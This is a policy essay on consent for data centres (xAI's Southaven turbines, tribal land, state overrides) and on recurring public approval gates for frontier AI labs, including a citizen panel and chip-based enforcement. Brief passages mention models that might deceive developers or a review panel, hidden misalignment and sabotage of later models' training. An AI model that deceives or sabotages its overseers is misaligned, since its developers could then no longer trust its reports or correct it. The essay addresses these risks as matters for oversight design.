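xAI put the power plant for its second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state regulator told the company that its turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). By April 2026 the NAACP had counted at least 27 turbines. In July 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 59. Later that month the company agreed with the regulator to remove 69 by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to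 remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

Lawyers for the opponents called the agreement "a stark reversal" of a promise to run the turbines for only one year, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* (2026). The 12-month limit was weak from the start because it applied to each turbine, not to the plant, so a company could comply indefinitely by replacing every turbine after 11 months.

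Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. It met on an election day in Jackson, nearly three hours from Southaven, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The regulator said its own staff and federal officials had thoroughly checked the air-quality analysis, Mississippi Today reports. The NAACP objected that the analysis relied on xAI's own modelling and understated the pollution. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld its decision after a two-day hearing in November. Shortly before that hearing, Elon Musk announced two more data centres at the Southaven site, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026).

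The opponents have done better in court. The NAACP sued in April under the Clean Air Act, and the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. The court refused in October, and on 30 October it also rejected xAI's request, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as mobile equipment and that the state's assurance did not bind the court. The company could owe up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost up to about $45 million, which a project worth billions could absorb. If the court counted 27 violations, one per turbine, the maximum for the year would be about $1.2 billion.

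The pollution also crosses the state line. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the plant are Black. These Tennessee residents cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who control the plant's permits, and they could not have voted in a Southaven referendum if the city had held one.

### Data centres on or near Indigenous land

In January 2025 the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta objected to Wonder Valley, a huge data centre complex that the businessman Kevin O'Leary planned to build on its traditional territory. Its chief said nobody had consulted the nation first. In New York State, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation sued the same year over a data centre planned for an industrial park beside its reservation. Neither nation owned the land in question, and the governments responsible for approval did not require the nations' free, prior and informed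 consent. US law requires federal agencies to consult tribes about some projects the agencies fund or permit, but tribes cannot veto those projects.

A tribe has much more control over its own land. Under a 2012 US law, a tribe with federally approved leasing rules can lease land to a business for 25 years, with up to two renewals of 25 years each, without federal approval of each lease. If the lease lets the company alone choose to renew, the tribe decides once for 75 years. If each renewal needs the tribe's agreement, the tribe can refuse after 25 and 50 years, but those are long intervals for a data centre whose owner may replace the chips every five years or so. A tribe can also negotiate shorter terms.

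### When a state or a lawsuit overrides a refusal

Towns have only the powers their states allow them. In 2025 West Virginia barred counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state certifies. The host county keeps 30% of the property tax from those data centres, and most of the rest goes to state funds. States have a fair argument for some control, since a power line or a tax base serves more than one town. But noise is a local problem, and a state could override a town's ban on data centres while leaving its noise limits in place.

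States can also override a town that wants a data centre by imposing a statewide moratorium. Legislators in 14 states proposed one in early 2026, and Data Center Watch reports that Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first.

A lawsuit, like a state law, can override a community's refusal. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 2,300 residents, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle would use. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead.

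In return, the developer promised limits on water use and about $14 million for fire services, farmland and a community fund. This kind of contract, called a community benefit agreement, can secure things that zoning cannot, and a court can enforce it. But $14 million was about 0.2% of the project's announced cost of $7 billion, and the township negotiated after it had been sued, when refusing was no longer safe. The agreement also gives residents no later vote on the project.

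### Jobs, taxes and the next town

Data centres can bring a town a lot of tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes from them. Most of the jobs are in construction. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that as many as 1,500 people may work on building a typical data centre, but that it employs only about 50 full-time once it is running. A town therefore benefits much less if it gives up most of the tax to attract the project.

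After the Port Washington vote, the Data Center Coalition, which represents developers, argued that a trend of local refusals could weaken US competitiveness and national security. Another objection is that a refusal achieves little because the developer moves elsewhere. A developer that can ask enough towns will probably get a yes eventually, just as a company that keeps asking one community will. The town that agrees may be the one that most needs the money or has the weakest rules.

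xAI expanded into Southaven, Mississippi, while groups in Memphis were fighting its first permit, but it is unclear whether that opposition drove the move. Memphis never refused the company, and cheap land or a quick answer from Mississippi's regulator could also explain the choice. A refusal that moves a project can still do some good, for example if the project leaves a town with a strained aquifer for one with plenty of water. The argument that projects will just move is strongest against refusals that aim to stop AI itself, because the lab can train the same model in the next town.

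### What residents can judge

Neighbours are well placed to judge noise, smells, traffic and their own bills, but they need help judging other effects, such as whether a data centre caused a change in the water. Near Meta's site in Louisiana, residents have complained since construction began that their tap water is brown, but only testing could establish the cause. Air pollution is even harder to notice. An independent study found that the Southaven plant had raised local emissions, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX power plant caused local emissions to jump, study finds*. Residents could not have measured that increase without help.

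A town has no comparable advantage in judging the model, and it may not know which models a lab trains there. SpaceX shares its Memphis-area data centres with the federal government and other technology companies, so residents who voted to close a site because they feared one model would also cut off those users. Residents might instead approve a site because their water was clean and their taxes had fallen, but their vote would not mean that an illustrator in Manila or a patient in Nairobi had accepted the model.

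A local approval process therefore suits the data centre as a building. Labs should not cite a town's approval as public consent to the models they train there, and people worried about those models need a different process.

### What a renewable permission would add

Projects often grow after a town has approved them. In December 2024, months after Colossus opened, the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would expand it from 100,000 chips to at least a million. Promises also change. Harress reports that officials at the utility Entergy have backed away from assurances that other customers would not pay for the power equipment serving Meta's Louisiana project. Under a one-time permit, residents have no say in either kind of change. A renewable permit could require a review whenever a project expands or a promise about bills is broken, and a wider review every five years, when the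 large environmental permits come up for renewal.

The community has to write recurring reauthorization into the first agreement, because it probably can't impose it once the data centre is built. Tax relief is the easiest place to start. Suppose a town forgives a developer $20 million a year for 20 years. Voting every five years would commit the town to $100 million at a time instead of $400 million at once. If the town refuses to renew, the developer pays the same tax as everyone else and keeps operating. This also limits hold-up, because residents can't demand more for renewal than the relief is worth.

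Stronger orders are possible, but some take longer and cost more.

| Order if approval is not renewed | How feasible it is |
|---|---|
| Build nothing more and draw no extra power | Easy, if the town has permitted one building at a time |
| Pay full taxes | Easy, if the relief has an end date |
| Use less power or water at peak times | Feasible. A lab can save a training run and resume it later, but must move customer services to another site |
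| Remove on-site turbines | Feasible over months, as xAI's agreement in Mississippi suggests, if other power is available |
| Close the site | Possible over a year or more. The owner can move the chips but not the building, and may claim compensation |

Closing a data centre can also hurt the residents who voted to close it. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on power equipment for the site and recovers it in equal parts over 20 years. If the site closes after five years, $1.5 billion remains unpaid. Shared among a million other customers, that comes to $1,500 each. Residents who knew this would probably renew almost any project. The developer should therefore guarantee the whole sum before construction begins, and the guarantee should apply whether residents refuse renewal or the company decides to leave.

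## A recurring gate for a frontier lab

A town's permit covers a data centre but not the models in it. The lab decides what to train there, how to use the result and when to release it. The leading labs have written rules for these decisions, and governments have begun to add their own.

### How labs approve their own work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, lists four AI abilities that call for stronger safeguards. The first two are helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third is having enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, such as tampering with the training of later models. The fourth is automating or greatly speeding up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

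Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and the riskiest of its internal ones. Staff draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do next. They normally decide before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who watch over the company's public mission. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks.

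Each report must also explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. Two people who work for the company make that judgement on behalf of everyone else.

The public sees a redacted version, while at least 200 employees can read the full text. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model has crossed the research-automation threshold and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. The trust can also ask for one. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

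The first version of the policy, from 2023, was firmer: according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Once a model can automate AI research, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In other cases it may pause but has not promised to. The July 2026 text was the ninth version in under three years.

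Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good example of what a repeated review can catch. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company also downgraded its February verdict and decided for itself how to respond.

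Anthropic's staff were also heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A gate that applied only to public release would not have covered that use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development too. A group of employees makes recommendations, and the company's leaders accept or reject them. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not specify how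 certain it must be that its safeguards work.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. Before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level", staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body decides whether to accept it. The same procedure applies to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

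### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't let it refuse a model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

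Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. A code of practice that most leading labs have signed normally requires an updated report on those models at least every six months. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But companies don't need to renew permission to keep a model on the market, where it stays unless the Commission acts. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code.

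Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

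### Proposals from the labs to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also proposes a legal limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. The law he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would also require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the labs. He writes that any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

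*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports a proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next models from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic itself decides when these delays end.

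Also on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that passing each limit would require evidence of adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

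Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful answers and could make it much better at hacking, for example, without making it much better at predicting text.

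| Rule or proposal | What recurs | Who can stop a model under it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A Risk Report every three to six months | Two company officers, sometimes the board and trust |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | A review when a model reaches a threshold | The company |
| Californian and New York laws | Reports to the state and public | Nobody outside the company |
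| EU AI Act | Updated reports on the most capable models | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER and SAFE AI | Government evaluations | The government |
| MONITOR | Approval before a release | The government |
| OpenAI's capability limits | A decision at each limit | The labs, by agreement |

The companies' reviews are recurring gates, but the companies themselves decide whether they pass. Under MONITOR, each new model would need an approval that the lab could not give itself, but none of these arrangements lets affected people decide.

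### Choosing the decisions and the deciders

The best gate for a lab would cover four steps: starting a training run larger than any already approved, using a new model to help build its successor, offering the model as a service, and publishing its weights. Labs update their products too often for a public body to consider every change, and a gate only at public release would not cover internal use. Approval of a training run could include limits on internal use, so the body would not have to meet again as soon as training ends.

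A regulator has the expertise to test models and the power to enforce a refusal, but no special knowledge of how much risk other people want to accept. Legislators are elected but cannot examine each model. A vote of users would leave out everyone who avoids the product. A workable compromise is for the regulator to reject any model above a maximum level of risk, and for a panel drawn by lot to decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The law would forbid the regulator from licensing any step the panel had refused.

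A panel of 150 is large enough to reflect a clear public preference. If 60% of the public would refuse a model after hearing the evidence, a majority of the panel would refuse it about 99% of the time. If only 55% would refuse, the figure falls to about 88%. When a vote is that close, the organisers could hold a second one with a new panel.

The panel would come from the country that licenses the lab, because that country's government can enforce the panel's decision. Other countries could set up panels to decide whether the lab may offer its service to their own residents. But those panels could not stop the training, and the residents would still be exposed if it caused a catastrophe. Only an agreement between governments would give them a say in whether the training goes ahead.

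### Evidence, timing and reasons for refusal

The panel needs test results, a list of incidents, an account of what has changed since the last vote and a comparison with the lab's earlier promises. Auditors who already work inside the lab are a better source for this than the lab itself, which wants approval, or experts hired by the panel, who would have to start from nothing each time. This is true only if the regulator chooses the auditors and pays them from a levy on all labs.

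Such auditors may soon be common. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory, independent audits. An auditor the lab selects and can dismiss meets only part of that request. Auditors should also write a short summary for the panel, since Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long.

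Votes could be scheduled by the calendar, by the release of each major model or by the amount of computing power used. For a lab that produces a major model every six months, a six-month term would fit both the calendar and the releases. The panel should also meet early if a model reaches a new capability threshold, if it causes serious harm, or if somebody discovers that an important safeguard has failed. The problem with the contractor filters would have qualified. Anthropic already promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. A gate could require the panel to make a decision after the same finding, in addition to the published analysis.

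The auditors, the regulator or a quarter of the panel should each be able to declare that a trigger has occurred.

The permitted reasons for refusal can be narrow or broad. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have allowed the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Companies gain certainty from fixed thresholds like these, but the thresholds can exclude small harms to many people. A model that cost a million people $900 each would do $900 million of damage and stay below the limit.

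The panel should have the broadest grounds for refusal before a step that nobody can undo. It could refuse a larger training run or the release of weights for any reason it was willing to publish. Once customers depend on a running service, the panel should need evidence that the lab has broken an agreed limit to order anything more than a short pause. This would give the lab some security without obliging the panel to approve future models. Panel members would receive a fixed daily payment and could not negotiate benefits for themselves, which would remove one motive for hold-up.

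### When the panel reaches no decision

If approval expires because a lawsuit has stopped the panel from meeting, the rule proposed here keeps the current model in service but bars any larger training run. Hospitals and businesses keep the tool they depend on, and the lab keeps its income but needs a decision from the panel before it can start a larger run.

The limit "no larger training run" has to count all the computing power that goes into a model and its predecessors. Otherwise, a lab could get around it by dividing one large run into several smaller ones or by continuing to train the current model. More efficient training methods would also weaken the limit. In an example from Anthropic's policy, researchers make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a lab using the same amount of computing power could achieve as much after six months as it could have achieved at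 the start with √3, or about 1.7, times that amount. A limit on computing power would therefore need a limit on measured capability alongside it, and the dispute over perplexity suggests that one measure will not be enough.

### Why published weights need consent beforehand

When a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which someone could download in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Anyone with a copy can then run the model without the lab's filters, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass it on.

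A legal order to delete the file would almost certainly fail. If 1,000 people had copies and each had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would do so is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

That is about one in 23,000, and a single remaining copy is enough to restore the rest. Chips that check for permission could stop some people from running the model, but not those with older chips.

A renewal vote would therefore be useless after the lab publishes the weights. The lab should first offer the model as a service for at least a year, and the panel should vote on publication only after seeing how people used and misused the model. A two-thirds majority for publication would be reasonable because the panel cannot undo a mistaken approval. Thieves can also copy weights, so the panel should have evidence on security before it allows the lab to train the model.

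### An illustrative year

The following example uses invented figures. A lab completes a major model every 180 days, and a panel of 150 meets for six days before each release. Members receive $200 a day. Two sessions a year cost:

150 × 12 × $200 = $360,000

This pays only the stipends. Travel, accommodation, auditors and staff could cost several times as much.

On the first day, the auditors report on whether the lab kept its earlier promises. Over the next two days, members question the lab, its critics, and people who expect to gain or lose from the new model, such as patients and illustrators. The members then discuss the evidence in small groups for two days. On the last day, they vote by secret ballot, first on whether the finished model may go into service and then on whether a larger training run may begin. If the panel voted 96 to 54 for the service and 79 to 71 against the larger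 run, the lab could sell the new model while it prepared a better case for the larger run.

The review takes 60 days, including the audit. If it starts after training ends and the next run has to wait for the result, the cycle grows by a third, from 180 days to 240. The lab would then complete about three models in two years instead of four.

If the review runs alongside the last 60 days of training, it adds much less time. The auditors can test unfinished versions, and the panel can approve the model on condition that the final results stay within stated limits. If the last tests take ten days, the cycle grows by about 6%, to 190 days. A model may gain an ability late in training, so results outside the limits must cancel the approval and reconvene the panel.

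The delay is likely to cost far more than the panel. If the new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, a 60-day wait would cost the lab $300 million and a ten-day wait $50 million. A lab that had to pay for the delay would have a strong reason to give auditors access early.

### Enforcement by licence, contract or chip

A licence is the simplest means of enforcement. A law like the MONITOR Act could require a licence for each release and each large training run, and make the panel's approval a condition of getting one. Courts could then order a lab that disobeys to stop, and fine it more than it gained. But a licence can be enforced only within the government's jurisdiction, and only after somebody detects a violation.

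A lab could agree by contract to follow the panel's decisions, even without a new law. Its cloud providers, investors or government customers could require this for the part of the work they supply or pay for. But they might waive the requirement if they wanted the new model themselves, so the contract should give the body that runs the panel its own right to sue.

Chips could enforce a refusal more directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed technology in which a secure processor controls an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. A set of approvers, probably major states, would sign the rules that the chip must follow. Each set of rules would last for a fixed time, such as three months. The hardware would have a built-in lapse rule, so a chip that received no new rules by then would lock or fall back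 to a restricted list of permitted uses.

If every approver had to sign, each would have a veto. One state could then refuse to sign until the others gave it money or technology, and a state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could use its veto to shut down everybody else's. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules. But approvers who dislike a new restriction might then secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres.

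Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the veto as a benefit, since AI development could then proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders. They think this would be most practical if research chips were separate from those that serve customers. A refusal would then stop research while existing services continued, which closely matches the lapse rule above. In their scheme, states give the approval, not citizens, but a government could commit to signing only after its own panel had voted.

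Another version would require each chip to hold an operating licence from the government of the country where its owner uses it. This is easier for one country to adopt, but it would let that government disable the chips of a company or critic it disliked. Aarne and Petrie would reduce this risk by accepting a licence from any one of several states, so that no single government could switch off a chip. But a lab refused by a national panel could then seek a licence abroad.

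No chip can detect every danger from the calculations it performs, and chips already in use lack these controls. Governments would also have to prevent tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If somebody hid 1,000 compromised devices in the supply, inspectors would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of examining at least one. For now, a licence with inspections is the realistic option, and expiring chips could strengthen it later.

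### Rivals, secrets and public expertise

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic makes a related argument about careful and careless companies. Both are strong arguments against a gate that one lab adopts alone. A national law would slow all the labs in that country equally, but foreign rivals could still catch up.

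How fast they would do so depends on the delay. Suppose a country's labs lead by 180 days and foreign labs keep producing a model every 180 days. A review that adds 60 days to each cycle would use up the lead after three models, or about two years. One that adds ten days would use it up after 18 models. A country acting on its own can therefore require a short review, but a long one probably requires an agreement with its rivals.

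Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether such an agreement could last. In a simplified version, keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state that cheats first has a 75% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the chance of catastrophe in an open race is *d*, cheating is worth:

(1 − *d*) × 0.75 × 1.5

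This is less than 1 when *d* is above about 11%, close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie report. Cooperation is therefore possible even between states that care only about themselves, but only if both believe the risk is about that high, because a government that put it at 2% would cheat.

A lab will also object that the evidence contains trade secrets and information useful to criminals. Some of it does, and the panel's 150 randomly chosen members should not receive instructions for defeating a weapons filter. Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers read a Risk Report with only legally required redactions, under a duty of confidentiality. The auditors could read the evidence for the panel on the same terms and publish their conclusions. Members would have to trust people who had seen more than they had, so they should be able to question the auditors in private and ask for a second opinion.

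A nurse or a bus driver cannot become an expert on AI safety in six days, but panel members do not need to decide whether a test was well designed, because the regulator and auditors can do that. The experts' conclusions often still leave a large judgement to somebody else. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced one kind of severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that its tests had missed. It also considers catastrophic harm from such a flaw "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A panel can ask what probabilities those words stand for, how much the experts disagree, and what people would receive in return for the risk. If the experts cannot give even a rough range of probabilities, the panel has a reason to approve less.

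### Capture, lost benefits and elected legislatures

A lab can influence its own gate by funding research, advertising to the public from which the panel comes, offering regulators well-paid jobs, and shaping the law. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill Anthropic circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies for Congress to act on. Anthropic later called for stronger measures in Amodei's essay, so the draft may not reflect what the company would accept today.

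Drawing a new panel for each vote makes private lobbying harder, since the lab does not know in advance whom to persuade. The law could also ban contact with panel members outside the hearings and make the regulator disclose its meetings with labs. A newer risk is that a model able to deceive its developers might also mislead the panel. Anthropic expects that its models may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and its August report already includes Claude's review of the assessment. Auditors therefore need some tests that do not rely on the lab's own models.

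Refusal and delay can also harm people who had no vote. Suppose a new medical model would save 100 lives a day, but an accident involving it would kill a million people. In a 60-day delay, 6,000 people would die whom the model would have saved, so the review is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the review runs alongside training and adds only ten days, the delay would lead to 1,000 deaths, and the required reduction would be 0.1 points. The panel should hear from people who would benefit, including some from abroad, and should be able to approve an urgent medical use while it considers a general release.

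Finally, some people will argue that elected legislatures already give consent on the public's behalf. Legislatures can ban a model, license it or leave the decision to companies, and they would have to create this gate. Their members also answer to voters, whereas a panel disbands after six days. But the question of whether one lab should train one model rarely decides a general election, and a legislature that has passed no rule has not necessarily approved of what labs do.

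The two can work together if the legislature can overturn a panel's refusal by a recorded vote, after reading the panel's reasons. The panel could then stop a lab on its own authority, but the elected legislature would make the final decision. A minister or agency head should not have the same power, because it would be too easy to use quietly. The legislature should not be able to exempt a single company from the regulator's maximum level of risk. It could change that limit only by passing a new law that applies to every lab.
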